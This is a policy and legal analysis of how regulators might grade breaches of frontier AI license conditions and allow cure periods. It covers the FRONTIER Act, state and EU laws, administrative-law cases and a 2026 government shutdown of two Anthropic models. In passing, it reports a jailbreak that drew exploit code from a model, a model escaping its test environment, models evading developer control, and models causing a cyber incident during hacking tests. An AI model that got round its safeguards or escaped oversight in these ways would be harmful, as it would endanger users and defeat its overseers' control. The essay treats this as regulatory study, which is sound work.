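# Materiality and Cure Periods for Breaches of Frontier AI License Conditions

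## License conditions, breaches and the two responses to them

A frontier AI license would be a government permission to develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models, subject to conditions. When a holder breaches a condition, the regulator has to choose between ordering a correction and suspending the license. Suppose one licensee files its safety evaluation report three days late, and another deploys a model without running the required evaluation. Both have breached their licenses, but almost anyone would give the late filer a new deadline and stop the other licensee's release until someone has tested the model.

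It is harder to explain the difference in a way that also covers the cases in between. The late report might be the licensee's ninth in a year, or the model might have gone on sale during those three days. The untested model might be a lightly edited copy of one that passed every test a month earlier. A fixed penalty for each condition gets some of these cases wrong, so the regulator needs a way to judge the breach itself. At one end of the range, a material breach is serious enough, through its effect on safety or on the regulator's trust in the licensee, to justify more than an order to correct it. At the other end, a technical breach is still a breach but has little effect on safety or on the regulator's ability to oversee the licensee.

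### Where the idea of a frontier license comes from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early and detailed version of the licensing idea. Its 24 authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, companies that such a license would bind, though the paper notes that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse all of it. It defines frontier models as foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) with capabilities that could pose severe risks to public safety. It cites air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents. Operators in those industries need permission before they start, which lets the government review the activity before any violation instead of only imposing a fine afterward. They also report regularly to the government and follow safety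 rules.

They would license wide deployment, much as governments approve drugs for sale, and perhaps development too. The case for a development license is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies test models and use them internally well before then. Events have since strengthened this case. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable pre-release model had caused a cyber incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. A license required only for public release would not have covered the pre-release model.

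*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides frontier AI development into three stages and uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how licensing each might work. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another before offering the finished model to customers. A government could also issue a single license at the outset, with duties that apply at every stage. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already included licensing for advanced models in a bipartisan framework they proposed in 2023.

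A third version, from the campaign group ControlAI, sets numerical thresholds. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a training license for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, a compute license for data centers that can perform more than 10^17 such operations per second, and an application license for developers who build products on a licensed model. A data center at the compute threshold running at full speed would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. So the compute license would bind many firms that never train a frontier model, and a regulator could expect a fair number of small breaches from them.

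These proposals concentrate on who should need a license and what it should require, and they mostly leave open how to handle breaches. Anderljung and colleagues write that a developer would keep its deployment license by demonstrating compliance with safety standards. Read literally, this would put the license in doubt after any breach. Elsewhere they reserve the harshest measures, including revocation, for "particularly egregious" cases. Their example is a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores explicit instructions from the regulator. Nearly every breach a regulator handles will be less serious than that.

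### What the conditions would require

The duties in these proposals are of four kinds: security, evaluation, deployment limits and reporting.

Security conditions protect the model from theft and leaks. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, most need protection because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Smith's examples include an insider-threat program, which guards against employees who might steal or leak the model.

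An evaluation condition requires the developer to assess what its model can do. For example, a license might require the developer to test before release whether the model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon. Smith proposes that developers repeat such tests at regular intervals during training and continue them after deployment.

The results of those tests then shape the deployment limits. If a model is dangerous in some uses but safe in others, Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the developer check customers' identities, bar certain applications or restrict fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). They suggest carefully monitoring a model with inconclusive results, perhaps for twelve months, before treating it as posing no severe risk.

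Reporting conditions keep the regulator informed. A typical one would require the licensee to report any accident above a set level of severity.

The four kinds of condition depend on one another, which makes them hard to rank. A deployment limit is only as good as the evaluation behind it, and the regulator may learn that a security measure has failed only because a reporting condition required the licensee to disclose it. A missing report can therefore be a clerical error or the only visible sign of a much more serious problem, and the regulator can't tell which without asking.

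### From breach to revocation

A license condition is a duty that a license places on its holder, and a breach is any failure to meet that duty, whether or not harm follows. A licensee can meet every condition and still release a dangerous model because the tests missed something. It can also breach a condition without making anything less safe. ControlAI's proposal includes a board with power to order the shutdown of "dangerous AI models or applications". That power depends on the danger, so it would apply even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

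After finding a breach, the regulator would ordinarily send a notice of violation, a written statement of the requirement the licensee broke and the facts behind that finding. The law requires this notice before some suspensions. The notice can start a cure period, the time the licensee has to correct the breach before a sanction follows. The licensee might cure a breach by filing a missing report or running a skipped test. During the cure period, the regulator can impose an interim safeguard, a temporary protection or restriction such as a bar on new customers for the affected model. Validation is the final check that the licensee made the correction and that it works.

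A fine takes money from a developer but leaves its license unchanged. Fines can also treat minor and serious breaches alike. S. 2938, a bill that Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bar deployment by any developer that does not comply with a federal evaluation program. The text on congress.wiki sets a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation, both for developers that fail in their duties to the program and for those that deploy despite the bar. If the late report in the opening example were one of those duties, the three-day delay would cost at least $3 million, at the same minimum daily rate as releasing an unevaluated model.

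Suspension is a temporary withdrawal of all or part of what the license permits, and revocation is the permanent withdrawal of the license. A regulator could suspend one model and leave a company's others on the market. It could suspend one use, for instance by barring a model from working as an autonomous agent on customers' computers while still letting it answer questions. Or it could suspend the company, which would stop everything the license covers, including training. The US government has already targeted particular models, though there was no license to suspend. In June 2026, PYMNTS reports, it used an export-control directive to call on Anthropic to suspend some access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

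How narrowly a regulator can suspend a license depends partly on what the license covers. Anderljung and colleagues observe in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity. If each deployment has its own license, a suspension affects only that deployment. If the company holds one license for everything, the statute must expressly allow the regulator to suspend part of it. Otherwise, the regulator can only suspend the whole license or leave it all in force.

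### Two ways to get it wrong

A regulator can suspend a license over a trivial breach. If it suspends a company for filing a document three days late, every customer who has built a product on that company's models loses service, even though the delay made the model no more dangerous. A broad suspension can also hinder the repair, since engineers cannot fix a model they are barred from working on. Anderljung and colleagues had a related worry that regulation in general might burden research on reliability and safety and so worsen the problems it was meant to address.

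Harsh responses to small breaches can also, over time, leave the regulator ignorant of large ones. According to the same paper, enforcement depends on adequate information. Much of what a regulator could know about a frontier developer has to come from the developer. If writing up a lapse that no outsider would have noticed could shut the company down, fewer engineers will write it up, and their managers will not press them to. The strength of this effect is an empirical question, but its direction seems clear enough.

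Unpredictability does similar damage. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the system behind the June 2026 directive as arbitrary, post hoc and the worst version of a licensing regime. It also suggested that a political feud lay behind the decision. No scheme for grading breaches would prevent a politically motivated decision, but a published one would make it easier to challenge.

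The opposite error is to accept a correction that does not fix the breach. The licensee that skipped its evaluation responds to the notice with a new internal policy and a promise to do better with the next model. The regulator closes the file, and the untested model stays on sale. The cure period has then done harm, because the regulator's records now list an open problem as solved.

A correction made in good faith can also come too late. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it shared only with researchers who applied for access. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. Meta was not under a license, but if a regulator had found weak access controls on the day of the announcement and allowed thirty days to fix them, more than three weeks of that period would have remained when the weights became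 public. Fixing the access controls after that would not have made the weights private again.

That difference in reversibility is a reason to suspend a model first and investigate afterwards when the possible harm is severe and permanent. A regulator can restore a wrongly suspended model the following week, although the interruption will hurt its users, but it cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. Applying the same reasoning to every breach would be a mistake. Late filings and incomplete records will probably far outnumber stolen weights, and a regulator that treats them all as emergencies will do more damage to users and to candid reporting than the breaches themselves could.

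### The missing statute

As of December 2026, the United States has no general statutory license for frontier AI. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was still in force, reviewed the government's existing powers, from the Defense Production Act to export controls. It concluded that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

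The Trump administration has disclaimed licensing. Its Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c), as printed in the Federal Register, states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing.

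Some critics think the framework that followed the order amounts to a license anyway. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes a de facto licensing system. Even if they are right, the framework is little help with breaches. The administration had not published it by mid-October, and outsiders could not be sure which models it covered, let alone what would count as a breach or how long a developer would have to cure one.

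The bill closest to a true frontier license is the one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, but considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The November elections improved its chances somewhat. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the bill is gaining support ahead of the new Democratic majority, though moderate Democrats may not back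 it. The penalties Wilkins lists include prison terms of up to 20 years for the worst offenders and ten-year bans from the industry for individual employees.

Other proposals would regulate without a license. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress has been slow with all of them. As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

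A future licensing authority therefore has no statute of its own to interpret. It can draw on these bills, on AI laws that already impose similar duties without a license, and on regulators in industries such as nuclear power and banking, who have long decided which breaches a licensee gets time to correct.

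## What current AI laws and bills say about correction before sanctions

Most of the laws and bills that cover frontier AI punish a breach with a fine. Some also include a power to stop a model, but it usually depends on how dangerous the model is, so a developer could miss reporting deadlines for years without triggering it. The laws and bills differ more on how long a developer accused of a breach has to fix it. A Texas law allows 60 days, while California's sets no time.

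The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt in Congress to settle when the government may stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23 with two more members from each party. It grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

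### Fines without a cure period

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the training threshold in ControlAI's proposal. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish and follow a safety framework (its rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models) and pay for an independent audit every year. Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours.

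Each violation of these duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day it continues counts as a new violation. The bill provides no cure period for ordinary breaches, so the US Attorney General and any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports can sue at once. Because $1 million a day is a maximum here, not a minimum as in Hawley's S. 2938, a court could impose a token sum for a harmless delay, though the bill lists no factors for setting the amount.

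One duty in the bill is a little like a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, which identifies the company and its main owners. The fine for breaching this duty is only $10,000 a day, but the Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction to enforce the bill's transparency and reporting duties, which include this one. On that wording, a breach could stop a model, but only through a court. The court could order an unregistered developer to stop operating its models until it files, or hold back a release until the developer publishes the safety information that must accompany it.

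The largest developers face something closer to a correction process. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a government-licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. At least every six months, the auditor reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards and recommends repairs. The company has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or plans to do, and the auditor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The company must send that opinion to Commerce within 30 days of receiving the original report. Commerce can order a further assessment to check the repairs, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. A developer that submits a poor plan on time has met its deadline, and the only remaining pressure is that Commerce has the auditor's unfavorable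 opinion.

The only licenses the bill creates are for auditors, and its rules for revoking them include a materiality test. Commerce must revoke an auditor's license if the auditor departs from its approved plan in a way that "materially impairs" its ability to do its job, which implies that Commerce can overlook smaller departures. But the bill also requires revocation if an auditor has failed to comply with its obligations, with no materiality qualifier. As drafted, this broader ground makes the materiality test redundant. For example, an auditor that concludes an earlier favorable finding no longer holds has seven days to report it, and read literally, the bill would require Commerce to revoke its license for reporting on the eighth day. Later regulations might soften this.

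### Emergency orders

A separate section of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary does not have to show that the developer broke any rule. "Imminent" means present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or evasion of its developer's control.

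The process begins with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination of risk. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, an opportunity to cure and an opportunity to be heard. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order and promptly offer the chance to cure afterward. The bill does not set a length for this cure period, so a few hours might be enough.

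The order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, the restrictions, the criteria for lifting them, and any corrective action that could remove the danger. The restrictions can be narrow. For example, the Secretary could bar certain users or uses, or prohibit use of the model without a named safeguard. The restrictions take effect as soon as the developer receives the order. Unless the order provides otherwise, they also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

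A developer has 10 days to request an expedited hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. The order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the decision, whichever comes first. If a developer requests a hearing on the first day and gets a decision on day 30, it is free of the order on day 37, even if it lost, unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then.

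The hearing's weakness is that the official who issued the order also rules on it, either personally or through a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary. Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds.

A final order requires a full written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts 90 days, so the two orders together can stop a model for at most 135 days without a renewal. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

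A developer can get an order lifted early by meeting the criteria stated in it. The Secretary must also lift the order, in whole or in part, once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. This route helps if the criteria prove too demanding or the danger passes for an unrelated reason. The Secretary has 14 days to answer an application. The bill assigns no burden of proof at this stage, so a developer claiming to have fixed its model would in practice have to supply the evidence. Defying an order can bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

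### What the separation gains and loses

The bill makes emergency orders depend on danger, so an official could not use one to shut a company down over paperwork, which is the worst fear about licensing. The government can also act against a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. Since the order is based on the danger and not the developer's past conduct, the natural time to lift it is when the danger has passed.

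This is a drawback when a breach hides danger. If a developer refuses to let its auditor examine a new model, the bill punishes the refusal with fines, but the refusal alone does not let the Secretary issue an emergency order. An emergency order requires evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which is what the developer is withholding. An injunction might eventually force the developer to give the auditor access, but until then the developer can weigh the fine against the value of staying on the market. The smallest company in the top tier has revenue of $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum daily fine would take about 22% of its revenue. For a company ten times as large, the fine would take about 2%, and some companies would pay that to release a model ahead of a rival.

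*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, similarly complains that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report several kinds of critical safety incident even if no harm occurred. For example, a model breaking out of its test environment would probably count as a reportable loss of control, but Commerce could suspend the model only if it found a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. The complaint is fair, but making every reportable incident grounds for suspension would discourage reporting. A narrower fix would let the regulator restrict a model for as long as its developer withholds the evidence needed to judge it.

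The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill, sets a looser test. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down, suspend or slow models that the government determines pose an "unacceptable risk" to public safety or national security, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026). This test would cover more of the intermediate cases, but it would also give the government wide discretion to decide which risks are unacceptable.

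### Cure rights elsewhere

The 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would require developers to publish and follow a safety framework and would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. Its three-line enforcement section would allow the attorney general to seek civil penalties for "material violations" and provide a "30-day right to cure".

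The materiality threshold and the 30-day cure period both help the developer. Minor violations bring no penalty, and material ones apparently bring none if the developer fixes them within 30 days. A company that released a model without the promised evaluation could run it in week four and face no penalty, even if the model turned out to be dangerous in the meantime. Giving developers an automatic right to cure material breaches also defeats the purpose of singling those breaches out. The proposal, which comes from a company that the rules would bind, does not define "material", exempt deliberate falsehoods from the cure right, or include a power to stop a model.

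The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, defines a cure more carefully. It prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime, and is not specific to frontier AI. The state attorney general must send written notice of an alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing. To avoid the suit, the company must fix the violation, explain in writing how it did so with supporting documents, and change its internal policies to prevent a repetition. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation the company fails to fix, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one.

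California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no cure period. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish its safety framework, breaks it, or misreports or fails to report an incident. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, which is assessed when the court sets the penalty, not when the state decides whether to sue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law lets an official suspend a model.

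Illinois lawmakers passed a third state frontier AI law, SB 315, in spring 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes its aim as more transparency and accountability for the largest models. All three state laws may be short-lived because the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the three laws as the Act's targets.

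The European Union's AI Act links withdrawal to breach more closely than any of the American texts. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the test is stricter for risk reduction than for withdrawal, even though risk reduction is the milder measure. The Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern, based on an evaluation, before it asks for risk reduction, while a withdrawal request need only be "necessary and appropriate".

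The EU AI Act sets no fixed cure period. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding. A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, or ignores a request under Article 93, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. A penalty that grows with turnover is much harder for a large company to treat as an ordinary business expense than a fixed daily sum is.

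| Law or proposal | Trigger | Time to cure | Penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | Breach of a transparency, reporting or audit duty | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for failing to register | Only through a court injunction |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk, with or without a breach | Some opportunity, of no fixed length | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order | Yes: 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
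| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Material violation | 30 days | Civil penalty, no amount given | None |
| California SB 53 | Breach of a publication, reporting or framework duty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, by severity | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Breach of a transparency or reporting duty | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |
| Texas AI governance act | Prohibited use of AI | 60 days | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable; $80,000 to $200,000 if not | Only through a court injunction |
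| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breach of a duty, or systemic risk | No fixed period; dialogue possible | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes: restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### The June 2026 directive

The US government used an export-control power, rather than any of the procedures above, when it forced a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the removal to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing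 how to exploit the flaw.

The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone and left its other models running. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern, and the evidence that followed was only verbal.

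The administration's reasons came out mostly through the press. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to Transformer, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model would have to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. This reasoning has some merit, because a model that finds exploitable flaws is most dangerous before defenders have patched them. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration's approach, allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

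But if the standard was the state of the government's own systems, Anthropic had nothing to correct. The next steps looked much more like a cure. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

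On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and customers regained Fable 5 on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) counts 18 days between the shutdown and the lifting of the controls.

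It is still unclear which change brought the models back. The department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised early government access to major new models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, which bear on the original concern, and computing power for government research, which has little to do with that concern. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a statement reprinted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. None of these accounts names a duty that Anthropic had broken, a period for fixing the problem before the shutdown, or a test Anthropic had to pass to get its models back.

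Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak would halt all new frontier releases if applied as a general standard. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

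It has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. The June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

Others objected to the procedure. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the June 2 executive order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing the government's testing process, and that the department acted before that process could have existed. Customers also had no say, and HSF Kramer describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian teams lost access to the models.

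The voluntary framework that grew out of the executive order does not fill these gaps. Trump rejected a draft that would have allowed 90 days for review instead of 30. The Brennan Center observes that it is unclear what happens if the time runs out before the tests are finished, or if the developer and the government disagree about a fix. The developer is formally free to go ahead. But OpenAI, which had not breached anything, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad release, as the Center for American Progress recounts.

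The FRONTIER Act, introduced three weeks after Fable 5 returned, would have changed some of this. The Secretary would have had to put the basis for the order in writing, state the criteria for lifting it, describe any corrective action that would help, and offer a chance to cure before or promptly after the shutdown. On the evidence Anthropic describes, though, the Secretary would have struggled to show a risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders, but an administration that gave another national security reason could argue that this limit did not apply.

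The hearing would have come too late in any case. If Anthropic had applied on June 13, the Secretary's decision would have been due by July 13, twelve days after customers regained access to the model. In a suspension that short, the developer depends almost entirely on the first notice to learn what to fix.

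## When the law requires a warning before a license is suspended

Before a federal agency opens a case to suspend most kinds of license, it must give the license holder a written warning and a chance to comply. This rule comes from section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, and it has exceptions for willful breaches and emergencies. It would cover a frontier AI license automatically unless Congress wrote an exemption. Congress wrote one for export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, their usual legal basis, which puts decisions made under it outside section 558. That exemption probably explains how the Commerce Department could give Anthropic only 90 minutes in June 2026.

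### The rule, clause by clause

The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* sets out the rule, which covers the "withdrawal, suspension, revocation, or annulment of a license". The Act defines "license" as all or part of any permit, certificate, approval, registration or other form of permission. So the rule would still apply if Congress called its AI license a "deployment approval", or if the regulator suspended only one of a company's models.

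Before starting proceedings, the agency must give the licensee written notice of the "facts or conduct which may warrant the action". An inspector's spoken complaint is not enough. A letter that alleges poor security without describing what went wrong would probably also fail, because the licensee would have no facts to answer.

The licensee must then have an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". A developer could demonstrate compliance by producing the evaluation report that the regulator thought was missing. If the report really was missing, the developer could achieve compliance by running the tests and filing one. Section 558(c) sets no minimum cure period, so the agency chooses the length unless another law sets it.

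The warning requirement does not cover fines. If its own statute allows, an agency can fine a licensee without warning, even for a first and entirely innocent breach.

The exceptions are for "cases of willfulness" and those in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The Act defines neither phrase, so their meaning comes from decisions of the federal courts of appeals, including several leading ones about livestock and fruit. These courts are called circuits, and most cover a region of the country.

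### What counts as a warning

In August 1984, federal inspectors at a Tennessee stockyard reweighed some cattle and found 11 animals to be 5 to 15 pounds heavier than the stockyard had recorded. Ten days later, the Department of Agriculture wrote to the operators, asking them to report within 15 days what they had done to fix the problem and warning that similar discrepancies could lead to suspension. A second check nine months later found differences of up to 55 pounds, and the department suspended the operators for 90 days. In *Parchman v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1988), the Sixth Circuit rejected the finding that the operators had broken the rules willfully, for lack of evidence, but upheld the suspension because the letter had given them notice and time to comply.

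A warning can also be too old to count as notice. In 1987 undercover inspectors sold hogs to a South Carolina buying station and found that its scale was weighing light, partly because a mouse had died inside it. The company's last written warning dated from 1976 and concerned another of its sites, which had passed an inspection in 1982. In *Hutto Stockyard Inc v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1990), the Fourth Circuit set aside a 90-day suspension because the old letters were not proper notice. The court also sent a $20,000 fine back to the department because officials had not considered the size of the business or its ability to pay.

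An agency can sometimes give notice through a general rule. In 1986 the Department of Transportation adopted a rule that it would revoke the certificate of any airline that stayed dormant for more than a year, and it sent the rule to Air North America, which had never begun flying. The department revoked the company's certificates 18 months later. In *Air North America v. Department of Transportation* (1991), the Ninth Circuit accepted this notice because the company knew what the rule required and had time to comply, but the court added that notice given when a rule is adopted would not always be enough.

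An AI regulator could try the same approach by sending each licensee a list of the breaches that lead to suspension. This would work best for duties that a licensee can easily check, such as meeting a filing deadline. A licensee required to keep model weights "reasonably secure" has much less warning of what the regulator will treat as a breach.

### What counts as willful

A breach can be willful without being malicious, but the circuits disagree about how careless a licensee must be. In the hog case, the Fourth Circuit required either deliberate wrongdoing or neglect of a known duty so gross that it amounts to the same thing. The court found no evidence that the company had shortchanged farmers on purpose. The company resold the hogs at the same recorded weight, so the scale's low readings cost it money too.

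The Ninth Circuit's *Potato Sales Company, Inc. v. Department of Agriculture* (1996) applied a lower standard. Under it, a breach is willful if the licensee intentionally does something the law prohibits, regardless of its motive or reliance on bad advice, or acts with careless disregard of the requirements. Potato Sales had put new lids on 7,554 cartons of New Zealand apples to make them look American. Its vice president had told the buyer that this was not customary, then ordered the lids and charged an extra $5 a carton. The court upheld the revocation of the company's license without a prior warning, even though it was a first offense.

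This disagreement could decide an AI case. Suppose a developer's lawyers wrongly advise that a lightly edited model needs no new evaluation, and the developer releases it untested. In the Ninth Circuit, the regulator could probably suspend the license without a warning, because the developer meant to release the model and bad advice is no excuse. In the Fourth Circuit, the developer could argue that following its lawyers' advice was not gross neglect. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit, but a licensing statute could send appeals to a court in Washington, D.C., instead.

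Obstruction is easier to classify as willful. In a case summarized by animallaw.info, a court found that two dog breeders who had refused inspections committed a willful violation, and it upheld their 90-day suspension. A developer that locked out an evaluator, when its license required access, would have trouble arguing that it was entitled to a warning first.

### Emergencies and lost trust

A broad reading of the exception for public health, interest or safety could easily eliminate the warning requirement. In the airline case, the Department of Transportation argued that it needed no warning because revoking dormant certificates was in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because agencies always believe, at least in theory, that they are acting in the public interest, so they would never have to warn anyone. It confined the exception to unusual emergencies, as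 other circuits had done. An AI regulator would therefore need evidence of a danger too urgent for a warning, and could not rely on the general dangers of frontier models.

Courts give agencies more discretion when national security is involved. In 2021 and 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) revoked the operating authority of several Chinese state-owned telephone companies. One of them, China Telecom, had promised in 2007 to take "all practicable measures" to protect US customer records from unauthorized access, and to notify security agencies whenever it applied to the FCC. The records remained accessible from China, and the company failed to report two applications. In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that these breaches justified revocation on their own, and that the FCC did not have to wait for harm.

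China Telecom argued that it should have had a chance to cure. The government answered that national security would have excused it from giving any warning, and the court observed that the company had not effectively refuted this. But the court did not need to settle the point, because the FCC had already given the company several chances to respond and to suggest safeguards short of revocation. The FCC had started with a show-cause order, which asked the company to explain why the FCC should not open a revocation case. This form would suit an AI regulator because it lets the licensee answer before proceedings begin.

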